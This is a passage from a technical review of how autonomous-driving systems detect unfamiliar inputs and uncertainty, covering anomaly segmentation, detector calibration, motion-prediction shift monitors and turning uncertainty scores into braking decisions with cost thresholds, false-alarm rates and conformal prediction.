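*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that Mask2Anomaly reached an sIoU of 60.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and an F1* of 69.8% on RoadObstacle21. The paper's method, VL-Anomaly, starts from the same mask-based network and adds features from a model trained on images and text. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, it raised AUROC from 0.936 to 0.960 and average precision from 46.0% to 69.5%. False alarms fell substantially, although AUROC changed little. On Fishyscapes Static, where the obstacles are pasted into the images, its AUROC was 0.987 and its FPR95 was 2.3%.

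The road-aware method from July 2026 also uses masks, but without retraining. With text prompts for unfamiliar objects, it reached an average precision of 75.0% on Lost & Found, the highest in its comparison. Without those prompts, it still improved on Maskomaly by 50 percentage points. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly task, it had an average precision of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9%, about the same as Maskomaly.

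An FPR95 of 2.9% is far lower than the 48% or more that Lafage and colleagues measured on MUAD, although the data differ. In an image with two million familiar pixels, it would still wrongly mark 58,000 of them, over 20 times the area of an average Lost & Found obstacle. If these pixels are scattered, the minimum size may remove most of them, but if they form one patch of unusual road surface, the car would detect an obstacle that isn't there.

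### Energy-Aware NECO

Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, combine energy with a score based on the direction of the features. They collect pixel features $h$ from familiar validation images, calculate their mean $\mu$, and use principal component analysis to find the directions $P$ in which they vary most. The directional score is the share of a feature's length that lies along those directions:

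$$\mathrm{NECO} = \frac{\lVert P(h-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a feature differs from the mean by 3 in a familiar direction and by 4 in an unfamiliar one, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Differences of 30 and 40 also give 0.6, because the ratio does not depend on the length of the difference vector. An unknown object whose features lie along familiar directions gets a score near 1, and the logits may then be the only sign that it is unusual.

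The method standardises the NECO and energy scores using their means and standard deviations on familiar images, then adds them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It needs one forward pass and no example outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on miniMUAD, a small subset of MUAD with little extreme weather or lighting.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.812 |
| Energy alone | 0.817 |
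| NECO alone | 0.828 |
| Energy and NECO combined | 0.854 |

The combined score beat the ensemble overall and separately in low light, bright light, low contrast and high contrast. But when the threshold was set to catch 98% of unfamiliar pixels, the ensemble wrongly flagged visibly fewer familiar ones. A car that must not miss obstacles would need a threshold in this range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that energy gives some difficult familiar pixels extreme scores, whereas averaging over an ensemble smooths out such extremes.

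The table gives one result per score with no measure of spread, so the gain of 0.026 over NECO alone could be partly due to chance. The images were also only 512 pixels wide. At that width, the 13-pixel box from the earlier example, taken from an image 2,048 pixels wide, would shrink to about 3 pixels, so the test provides little evidence about detecting distant debris.

### Weather affects boxes and classes differently

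An object detector outputs a box and a class, and either can be wrong. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, separated these two kinds of error by training networks on small images, each showing one main road user or traffic sign, cut from BDD100K, a dataset of American driving scenes. They tested the networks on other real-world datasets and on simulated rain and fog. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three networks. Box overlap is the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes.

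| Condition | Class accuracy | Accuracy, ensemble of five | Box overlap | Box overlap, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| Heavy fog | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.784 | 0.797 |
| Heavy rain | 0.729 | 0.775 | 0.769 | 0.768 |

Heavy rain reduced class accuracy by 22 percentage points and box overlap by 9. The ensemble recovered some of the lost accuracy but none of the lost overlap. Diet and colleagues conclude that fog harms boxes more than rain does, because it blurs the outlines of objects. In the table, rain harmed this network's boxes more than fog did, so the conclusion may depend on the architecture.

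The best uncertainty method also differed between the detector's two outputs, classes and boxes. For classes, the ensemble was usually better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout. In heavy rain, its calibration error was 0.013, against 0.028 for dropout. For boxes, dropout had the lower error on ordinary images (0.171 against 0.299) and in every other condition except heavy rain. Dropout placed right after the feature extractor worked well for classes but badly for boxes. A detector may therefore need a different method for each output.

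### Calibrating 3D boxes by familiarity

A 3D box has a centre, a size and a heading, and each can have its own variance. For the distance $x$ to the centre, a common training loss is

$$L = \frac{(\hat{x}-x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the prediction and $\sigma^2$ the predicted variance. If the error is 2 metres, the loss is 2.0 for $\sigma = 1$, 1.2 for $\sigma = 2$ and 1.5 for $\sigma = 4$, so it is lowest when the stated uncertainty matches the error. The network learns this match on familiar data, and snow or a new city can break it.

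Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, adjust both the class confidence and the variances according to how familiar each detection is. They use detectors with 900 object queries, internal vectors that each develop into one possible box. The method works as follows:

1. Run the trained detector on the training data and keep the query vectors that matched real objects.
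2. Fit a normalizing flow to these vectors for each class, which gives a density for any new query.
3. On held-out familiar data, measure how far each query's density is from the average, in standard deviations. Call this $d$.
4. Make the calibration depend on $d$.

For temperature scaling, the last step replaces the single temperature $T$ with

$$T(d) = T\,\bigl[1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,d)\bigr]$$

The calibration data determine $T$ and $s$, and $\gamma$ limits the correction. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the temperature can change by at most 20%. If $T$ is 1.5, a logit of 2 gives a confidence of 0.79 for a typical query and no lower than 0.75 for a very unfamiliar one. The limit prevents large corrections, but the confidence of a completely unknown object can therefore remain high. A similar factor adjusts the variances.

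Beemelmanns and colleagues also apply the idea to isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to the observed share of correct boxes. Their version uses a weighted sum of confidence and $d$ as the function's input.

They tested a camera detector (PETR) and a lidar detector (built on SECOND) on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving in Boston and Singapore. Artificial corruptions included snow, fog, motion blur and darkness for the cameras, and snow, fog and missing laser beams for the lidar. In a separate test, they trained and calibrated the camera detector on the Boston data and tested it on the Singapore data. The table gives the detection calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes, in percent. Both calibrated versions use isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class.

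| Test | Uncalibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Lidar, ordinary | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Lidar, corrupted | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration. Density added a useful 1.5 percentage points in Singapore but only about 0.2 on average on corrupted data, where it made some conditions worse. For the camera, density reduced the error in darkness from 8.4% to 6.5% but raised it in fog from 5.9% to 6.9%. For the lidar, it raised the error in snow from 7.4% to 9.0%. Density therefore did not reliably improve class confidence in bad weather. The benefit for position was clearer. On corrupted lidar data, the gap between stated and observed coverage of the true centre fell from 5.3% to 4.0% on average.

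The flow takes 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre processor, while a Gaussian mixture takes 0.6 milliseconds. The mixture is almost as well calibrated, with an error of 7.4% on the corrupted camera images compared with 7.2% for the flow, so it looks like the better choice for a car.

### Objects with no box

Calibration is measured only on the boxes a detector reports. Suppose ten pedestrians cross in heavy snow and the detector draws six boxes, all correct and with a confidence of 1. Its detection calibration error is zero, although it has missed four people. The gap in position coverage also leaves out false detections, because Beemelmanns and colleagues calculate it only for boxes that match a real object.

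Methods for detecting unfamiliar objects can have the same weakness. *SAFE* (2023) computes its OOD score from the features of each detected object. It reduced FPR95 from 48.3% to 17.7% on OpenImages, a large photograph collection. However, if the detector draws no box around an unfamiliar object, that object gets no score. The problem does not arise with the small images used by Diet and colleagues, because each contains an object and the network always draws a box.

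Ensembles could in principle reveal missed objects, since one network may detect what the others miss. But combining their outputs requires deciding which boxes from different networks show the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues grouped nearby boxes of the same class from six networks and discarded any box that only one network had produced. This removes false detections, but also real objects that only one network detected. In crowded scenes, the procedure also merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. The camera ensemble had a slightly higher calibration error than a single network (9.1% against 8.6%) and a lower mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality (33.2% against 38.3%). These results reflect the merging procedure as much as the networks, and a system that kept the solitary boxes as warnings might do better.

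Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some missed objects, because each of the 900 queries produces a possible box, even if its confidence is low. It also lets in more false boxes, and it doesn't help if no query responds to the object. A segmentation network provides a separate check because it scores every pixel, including those where the detector found nothing. The car could treat a group of unfamiliar pixels on the road, or lidar points above the road surface, as an obstacle even without a box. This check can also fail if dense fog hides the object from both the camera and the lidar.

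## Unfamiliar traffic situations in motion prediction and planning

A car can classify every object around it correctly and still be in an unfamiliar situation if the road layout or other drivers' behaviour is new to it. For example, a motion predictor trained in a town without roundabouts may receive the correct position and speed of every car on a roundabout, but it has not learned which way the cars go round.

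Motion predictors usually receive tracked objects and a map instead of pixels. A situation can be unfamiliar only because of its combination of positions, speeds and lanes, even if each part is ordinary. A high uncertainty score does not by itself indicate an unfamiliar situation, because uncertainty is also normal in familiar traffic. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car at a T-junction that does not signal. It may turn left or right, and more training data would not settle which.

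An advantage of prediction over perception is that the correct answer soon becomes visible. If the software predicts that a van will be 20 metres further on in three seconds, the car can check the van's position then, without a human labeller. The check comes too late for any decision based on that forecast, but it can inform later ones.

### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues use an ensemble inside the planner in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). Each member is an imitation model trained on recordings of an expert driver. Given a scene $x$ and a candidate plan $y$ (a sequence of future positions), member $k$ outputs $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, which is high if an expert would be likely to drive that way. On an unfamiliar road, the members may score the same plan very differently.

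Robust imitative planning (RIP) chooses the plan whose worst score is best:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \Bigl[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)\Bigr]$$

The last term rewards plans that end near the goal $\mathcal{G}$. A second version of RIP uses the members' average score instead of the minimum.

Suppose a car reaches its first roundabout in a country where traffic keeps right, and three ensemble members score two plans that end equally close to the goal.

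| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left onto the roundabout | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Slow down and turn right | −5 | −6 | −7 | −6 | −7 | 0.7 |

A planner that used only model 1 or model 2 would turn left, into oncoming traffic. The averaging version would do the same, because −5 is higher than −6. The worst-case version turns right, because −7 is higher than −12. In the worst-case version, one model's low score can rule out a plan. This helps here because model 3 is right about the left turn, but a mistaken low score could rule out a good plan in the same way.

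In practice, the planner starts from an initial plan and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from 64 typical plans taken from the training data instead. This was about 20 times faster and worked equally well on familiar roads, but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, calculates the variance of the members' scores for the chosen plan. If the variance exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the models learn from the expert's driving. With a threshold of 10, the worst-case planner in the example would go ahead and the averaging planner would hand control to the expert. The variance measures only disagreement. If all three members gave the best available plan a score of −30, the variance would be zero and AdaRIP would not hand over control, even though the plan would be untypical of an expert according to every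 member's score.

### Results on CARNOVEL and nuScenes

Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, to test RIP on new road layouts. The models learn from the simulator's rule-based autopilot in one town and then drive routes with features that town lacks. A trial succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an accident or traffic violation. The table gives success rates in percent.

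| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Single imitation model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| RIP, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| RIP, worst score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The method in the third row also uses an ensemble, but it gives each plan the highest score from any member. It did no better overall than the single model, so RIP's advantage comes from how it combines the scores. Whether the average or the worst score works better is less clear, since each task had only 40 to 110 trials and some standard errors were above 10 percentage points.

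Even the better version of RIP failed on 58% of the roundabout trials. On unusual turns, the averaging version had more infractions per kilometre than the single model, although it completed more trials. Standard tests would not have revealed the weakness on roundabouts. Filos and colleagues note that the single imitation model and another earlier method succeeded in almost 100% of trials on the usual CARLA test, which uses a second town with similar roads.

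They also examined whether uncertainty predicted crashes. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the uncertainty score four seconds before impact. The variance among RIP's members was a useful warning signal, but the single model's likelihood failed to detect the crashes. Each score was tested on crashes caused by its own model, so the two were not compared on the same scenes.

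Filos and colleagues show examples in which RIP detected a shift through its uncertainty but still failed to recover from it. AdaRIP succeeded more often on the hardest tasks as it received more demonstrations. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which is always ready to take over. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP may need many demonstrations and may forget earlier skills while learning new ones.

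The nuScenes task was to predict recorded paths in Boston and Singapore, without controlling a car. Worst-case RIP's predicted final position was off by an average of 7.45 metres in Boston and 8.09 in Singapore, compared with 8.22 and 8.91 for the single model. These results are weak evidence about distribution shift because the benchmark fixed the split between training and test scenes, and Filos and colleagues say they could not guarantee that the test scenes were shifted.

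### The Shifts vehicle-motion data

Malinin and colleagues published a dataset with a deliberate distribution shift. It contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. A model receives a detailed map and the first five seconds of vehicle and pedestrian movements, and predicts where vehicles will go in the next five.

The standard training set has 388,406 scenes from Moscow, all without rain, sleet or snow. The final test combines 26,865 new dry scenes from Moscow with 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather. The published counts imply that at least 79% of the scenes from these two cities are also dry, so the shift from training to test data is mainly in location rather than weather.

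Malinin and colleagues tested the averaging version of RIP with two kinds of network, a simple recurrent one and the imitation model that Filos and colleagues used. The error in the table is the average distance between predicted and true positions, weighted by the confidence in each predicted path.

| Model | Error in Moscow (m) | Error in new cities (m) | AUROC for detecting new cities |
|---|---|---|---|
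| Recurrent network | 1.10 | 1.41 | 0.528 |
| Five recurrent networks | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.521 |
| Imitation model | 1.55 | 1.88 | 0.518 |
| Five imitation models | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.509 |

All four models made larger errors in the new cities, but their uncertainty scores were almost useless for detecting the change. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the scenes contain ambiguity. For example, a busy junction in Moscow can be harder to predict than a straight road in Ann Arbor.

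The same scores were much better at finding poor predictions. To measure this, the researchers replaced predictions with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and calculated the area under the curve of remaining error. A random order would give half the total error on average, or about 0.54 for the ensemble of five recurrent networks and 0.58 for a single network. Ordering by uncertainty gave 0.258 for the ensemble and 0.293 for the single network. More than half of the ensemble's improvement therefore came from making better predictions, and the rest from ranking them better.

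When several futures are possible, the distance measure can give an implausible prediction the same score as a correct one. Suppose a car at a T-junction is equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right. A model that predicts both paths with a probability of 0.5 has an average error of 10 metres, because one path is correct and the other is off by 20. A model that predicts only the midpoint also has an error of 10 metres, although no driver would go there. Malinin and colleagues therefore added a measure based on likelihood, where lower is better. In a similar example they give, the two correct paths score about 1 and the midpoint about 51.

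The measured benefit of ensembles depends on the choice of measure. When the researchers repeated the replacement test with the likelihood measure, using five recurrent networks instead of one reduced the area from 12.9 to 10.6, but using five imitation models increased it from 14.3 to 15.2.

### Gradients from forecasting the past

A car cannot compute the error of a forecast until the future arrives, but it can test a model on movements it has already observed. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, use this idea to detect shift without changing the original predictor:

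1. Split a vehicle's observed path into an earlier and a later half.
2. Stretch the earlier half to the predictor's normal input length by interpolation, and pass it through the predictor's encoder.
3. Have a second decoder, trained on familiar driving, forecast the later half from the encoder's features.
4. Compare the forecast with what the vehicle did, and calculate the loss (the negative log-likelihood).
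5. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer, and use the gradient's length as the score.

On the Shifts data, the score detected the new cities with an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.568 for the best earlier method and 0.510 for the loss alone. De Vita and colleagues explain that the gradient measures how much the network's internal representation would have to change to fit the input.

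When a model predicts a single position with a normal distribution, two forecasts can have the same loss but different gradients. An error of 2 metres with a stated standard deviation of 2 metres gives a loss of 1.19, leaving out a constant. An error of 1.54 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre gives the same loss. The gradient with respect to the predicted position is 0.5 in the first case and 1.54 in the second, because the second forecast was more confident. Sensitivity to confident mistakes may therefore be part of the method's advantage.

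Training the network to forecast also matters. When De Vita and colleagues instead trained networks to reconstruct the whole path or fill in randomly hidden positions, the best gradient score had an AUROC of only 0.575.

An AUROC of 0.71 is still low for an alarm, because a random familiar scene would score higher than a random shifted one 29% of the time. The test also doesn't measure whether high scores coincide with poor forecasts, and RIP's scores did well on that criterion.

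Results on Argoverse, another driving dataset, were less stable. De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and tried to detect the missing behaviour. The AUROCs were 0.713, 0.703 and 0.792 respectively, each higher than those of three standard detectors. But the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the Shifts result, so a car's developer would have to know in advance whether a high or a low score means danger. They suspect that training did not converge properly after they removed so much data.

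The method did better at predicting collisions in a simple highway simulator. One second before impact, it distinguished collisions from safe driving with an AUROC of 0.961 at intersections, compared with 0.679 for the best alternative, and 0.958 on roundabouts, compared with 0.911. The score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute. However, a car travelling at 100 km/h is only 28 metres from a stationary obstacle one second before impact, and it needs about 48 metres to brake to a stop.

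### Monitoring errors as they arrive

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, compare predictions with the true positions once these are known and monitor the errors over time. One large error is weak evidence of unfamiliar traffic, because errors alternate between low and high even in familiar traffic. They model this with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state (low-error or high-error) switches at random and determines the likely size of the next error. The estimated chance of switching at each step ranged from 0.15 for cars following each other on a highway to 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians.

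Their monitor, DC-MMD, compares recent errors with those from familiar driving:

1. Collect a block of 50 errors and pair each with the one before it.
2. Calculate the distance $D$ between these pairs and the pairs expected in familiar driving. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match.
3. Update a running total: $W \leftarrow \max(0,\, W + D - \zeta)$.
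4. Raise an alarm if $W$ exceeds a threshold $b$.

Pairs of consecutive errors contain information about order that single errors do not. For example, the sequences "low, low, high, high" and "low, high, low, high" contain the same values, but the second switches between low and high more often.

Suppose the offset $\zeta$ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.5 and five blocks have distances of 0.04, 0.12, 0.03, 0.30 and 0.35. The running total after each block is 0, 0.07, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. The slightly unusual second block does not trigger the alarm, which sounds only after the fifth block, when the total exceeds the threshold.

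Guo and Su give two guarantees, adapted from earlier work on detecting changes in Markov models. With blocks of length $m$, the mean time to a false alarm is at least $m e^{qb}$, where $q$ is a positive constant. The worst-case average delay is at most

$$\frac{m}{s}\left(\frac{b}{s} + \sqrt{d}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{d} - \sqrt{a}$$

where $d$ is the distance between shifted and familiar driving minus $\zeta$, and $a$ falls as blocks get longer. Raising the threshold therefore increases the delay bound in proportion, while the guaranteed time between false alarms grows exponentially.

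The guarantees assume that the errors follow a hidden Markov model before and after the change, that the monitor has an accurate reference for familiar driving, and that the shift is larger than the offset. The delay bound is also meaningful only if $d$ is greater than $a$. The paper's formula gives an $a$ of at least 0.20 for blocks of 50, so with an offset of 0.05 the bound covers only shifts with a distance above 0.25.

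Guo and Su set the offset to the average distance of familiar blocks. Subtracting this average gives the total no drift in normal driving, although they say it makes the total drift downwards. The exponential guarantee therefore seems to need a larger offset.

The table compares DC-MMD with the best earlier sequential monitor on three sets of recorded driving.

| Data | DC-MMD, AUROC | DC-MMD, FPR95 | Earlier monitor, AUROC | Earlier monitor, FPR95 |
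|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway) | 0.93 | 24% | 0.88 | 36% |
| nuScenes (mixed urban) | 0.89 | 31% | 0.82 | 43% |
| ApolloScape (dense urban) | 0.84 | 39% | 0.77 | 51% |

The shifts in these tests were artificial. Guo and Su moved recorded positions by up to 1 metre, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They argue that such small changes resemble the effects of snow-covered roads or sensor failures. A monitor that tracks prediction errors can more easily detect a shift that more than doubles them. The tests therefore don't show how well it would work in a new city, where the errors of the Shifts models rose by about a quarter.

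The delays are also hard to convert into driving time. Guo and Su report an average of 17.5 time steps, less than one block of 50, which suggests that their implementation updates more often than the published algorithm, and they mention sliding-window updates elsewhere. The same table gives the mean time to a false alarm as about 2, with no unit, so readers cannot calculate the number of false alarms per hour. Whatever the exact delay, the monitor needs a run of bad forecasts before it can respond. It could detect that a car has been driving in unfamiliar traffic for some time, but it could not warn the car before the first unexpected manoeuvre.

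### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

An end-to-end driving model may not produce an object list or forecast that a separate monitor can check. RIP is one method for estimating uncertainty in such systems. Its models score plans directly from lidar data, but the evidence that it handles new road layouts comes from simulation.

Some newer models provide no uncertainty estimate with their plan. *AutoE2E* (2026), from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, describes an open-source model that turns camera images, a map and a route into a single trajectory. Its average position error over three seconds was 0.745 metres on recorded driving, and it has not yet been validated in driving where its decisions affect what happens next. Only 1.45 million of its 79.9 million parameters were trainable. An ensemble that retrained only these would take little compute, but all members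 would share the frozen camera features and any feature collapse in them.

A vision-language-action model is a network pretrained on images and text, then trained to output actions. Driving versions typically also output their reasoning as text. This text is not a substitute for an uncertainty estimate, because it may not match the action. As *AutoE2E* points out, research on these models mostly assumes that the two match without testing it.

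Two recent studies of uncertainty in vision-language-action models provide more direct evidence, but they tested robot arms, not cars. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to a trained model's weights and measure how much its planned actions change. The method runs the original model and four altered copies, so it needs five runs but no further training. An alternative is to keep the weights fixed and sample several actions, but the variation among them mainly reflects that a task can be done in more than one way.

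Across 6,000 simulated attempts with changed positions, scenes or objects, the altered weights predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling actions. The results ranged from 0.640 to 0.961 depending on the change. In another test, a real arm that had learned to pick up a green cup was given a black one. Over only 50 attempts, a detector of unfamiliar features did better than the altered weights, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.862.

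The size of the weight changes also needed tuning for each setting. The best value was 0.6 for the simulated arm and 0.1 for the real one, and at 0.3 the real arm's AUROC fell to 0.400, worse than chance. Lee and Har set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which limits false alarms on successful attempts to 5% under familiar conditions, but this limit does not apply after a distribution shift.

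*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one model. It compares the model's features with those of the training demonstrations and uses the variance of a Gaussian process as the uncertainty score. As in SNGP, the score rises with distance from the demonstrations. In simulated household tasks, the method performed about as well as a two-model ensemble and was up to about 50 times faster to compute. Like other feature-based scores, its score is vulnerable to feature collapse, which the method does nothing to prevent. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the robot's own state can also indicate which input is unfamiliar.

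Keller and colleagues found that the usual test mainly rewards a score for recognising which tasks the training data covered poorly. The score is much less useful for predicting which attempts at the same task will fail, because chance affects each outcome. For a car, the equivalent would be a score that identifies roundabouts as unfamiliar but cannot predict which approach to a roundabout will go wrong.

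## From an uncertainty score to a driving decision

An uncertainty score affects driving only if the car's software acts on it. The software needs a threshold, a rule for combining scores across frames and a set of possible responses. These choices depend on each other, because frequent false alarms may be acceptable if the car only slows down briefly, but not if it stops on a motorway each time.

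### Setting the threshold by expected cost

Let $p$ be the probability, given the current score, that the car faces a real danger. In that case, continuing as planned costs $H$ on average, and responding reduces this to $h$. The response also has a cost $S$ of its own, whether or not the danger is real. Continuing has an expected cost of $pH$ and responding has one of $S + ph$, so the car should respond when

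$$p > \frac{S}{H-h}$$

Suppose that on a quiet street an unnecessary stop has a loss of 1, a collision has a loss of 1,000, and the car can stop in time to avoid the collision. The car should then stop when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 0.001, even if the danger is 99.8% likely to be imaginary.

Stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. If it has a 5% chance of causing a rear-end collision with a harm of 1,000 units, $S$ is 50. If stopping prevents only 80% of the original harm, $h$ is 200, and the threshold rises to 50/800, or about 0.06. If $S$ were larger than $H - h$, the car should not stop in the lane even if the danger were certain.

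A car usually has more than two options. The table adds slowing down to the motorway example, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost if there is no danger | Cost if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 2 | 402 |
| Stop in the lane | 50 | 250 |

Continuing has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below about 0.003, slowing down when $p$ is between that value and 0.24, and stopping when $p$ is above 0.24. Having the option to slow down lets the car respond to weaker evidence and reserve stopping, which is dangerous, for stronger evidence.

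The rule needs a probability, but most uncertainty methods output a score on an arbitrary scale. Bayes' rule converts a score $s$ into the odds of danger:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of frames with a real danger, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ are how often the score occurs with and without danger. If one frame in 100,000 contains a danger and a score is 50 times more common in those frames, $p$ is only about 0.0005, which is below even the threshold for the quiet street. Developers can estimate $\pi$, $f_1$ and $f_0$ from recorded driving, but a distribution shift may change all of them.

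### False alarms per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame causes 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose an unfamiliar event occurs once in 100 hours and lasts five seconds, and the detector flags 95% of its 50 frames. The detector then raises about 48 correct alarms and 180,000 false ones in those 100 hours, so only about 0.03% of the alarms are correct. It would need a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 10 million frames to raise only one false alarm in 100 hours.

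With real monitors, too, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common danger is. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RiskMonitor, a small network trained to predict whether an end-to-end planner's path will lead to a collision. On recorded nuScenes driving, about 8% of the paths planned by the UniAD system came within a metre of another road user, which counted as a collision. At the threshold that caught half of these cases, 63% of alarms were correct. In NeuroNCAP, a simulator of dangerous situations, about half of the samples were collisions, and 95% of alarms were correct at the threshold that caught half of them.

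These figures imply similar false-alarm rates, 2.6% on nuScenes and 2.7% in the simulator. The monitor's alarms were more often correct in the simulator because collisions were more common there. If one plan in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 0.2% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

### Waiting for several frames

Requiring several alarms in a row removes isolated false alarms. If false alarms in different frames were independent, the chance of five in a row would be $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million, which is close to the rate needed for one false alarm in 100 hours. A real event lasting 50 frames would still almost certainly contain five alarms in a row. Waiting for the four extra frames takes 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres.

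Errors in consecutive frames are usually not independent, because the shadow or wet patch that caused one false alarm is often still there in the next frame. Suppose 5% of frames are still false alarms, but each is followed by another with a probability of 0.9. The false alarms then form about 180 runs an hour. About 66% of these runs last at least five frames, so the five-frame rule would still cause about 118 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one in 100 hours, the car would have to wait for 94 frames, or 9.4 seconds, by which time the real five-second event would be over.

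The distance to the obstacle also limits how long the car can wait before braking. A car at 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². If an obstacle first becomes visible at 40 metres, the car has 28 metres, or two seconds, for detection, confirmation and any delay in the brakes. At 10 frames a second, that allows at most 20 frames.

A running total, such as the one in Guo and Su's monitor, is more flexible than a fixed run because one quiet frame does not cancel all the earlier evidence. Guo and Su found that their monitor detected shifts with 15 to 35% less delay than the strongest earlier sequential monitor, with a similar time between false alarms. In their model, a phase of high or low forecast error lasts about seven steps on average when cars follow each other on a highway, but only about one step in areas crowded with pedestrians. The best waiting time therefore depends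 on the traffic. Guo and Su do not connect the alarm to the planner's fallback, which they leave to future work.

Correlation between frames also limits how much a test can show, since a thousand frames of one wet road are closer to one observation than to a thousand independent ones. Xiong and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes. The 63% share of correct alarms on nuScenes has a 95% interval of 41% to 88%, which is wide because the data contain only 150 test scenes. To support a claim of at most one false alarm per 100 hours with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 hours of representative driving with no false alarms, assuming that separate false alarms occur independently.

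### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a guaranteed coverage, without assuming that the network's own uncertainty is correct. Suppose a motion predictor made these nine errors, in metres, on held-out calibration data: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. The developer wants a radius around the next predicted position that contains the true position at least 80% of the time. With $n$ calibration errors and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the radius is the error at rank

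$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth smallest error is 1.4 metres. A planner could then keep at least 1.4 metres of extra clearance from the predicted position.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the nine old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. Coverage of 95% needs more data, because the formula gives a rank of 10 and there are only nine old errors. With nine, the only radius that guarantees 95% coverage is infinite.

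The guarantee also holds only on average. Coverage could be 85% in daylight and 35% at night, and if 90% of the driving took place in daylight, overall coverage would still be 80%.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability because the new errors come from different conditions. If snow doubled every error, only five of the nine calibration errors would still be within 1.4 metres, so coverage would drop to roughly half. Consecutive frames of one drive are not exchangeable even without a shift. For classification, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels, such as cyclist and pedestrian, but the set cannot contain the correct label for a deer if the network has no deer class.

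Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin as results come in. After each forecast, it updates the working miss rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

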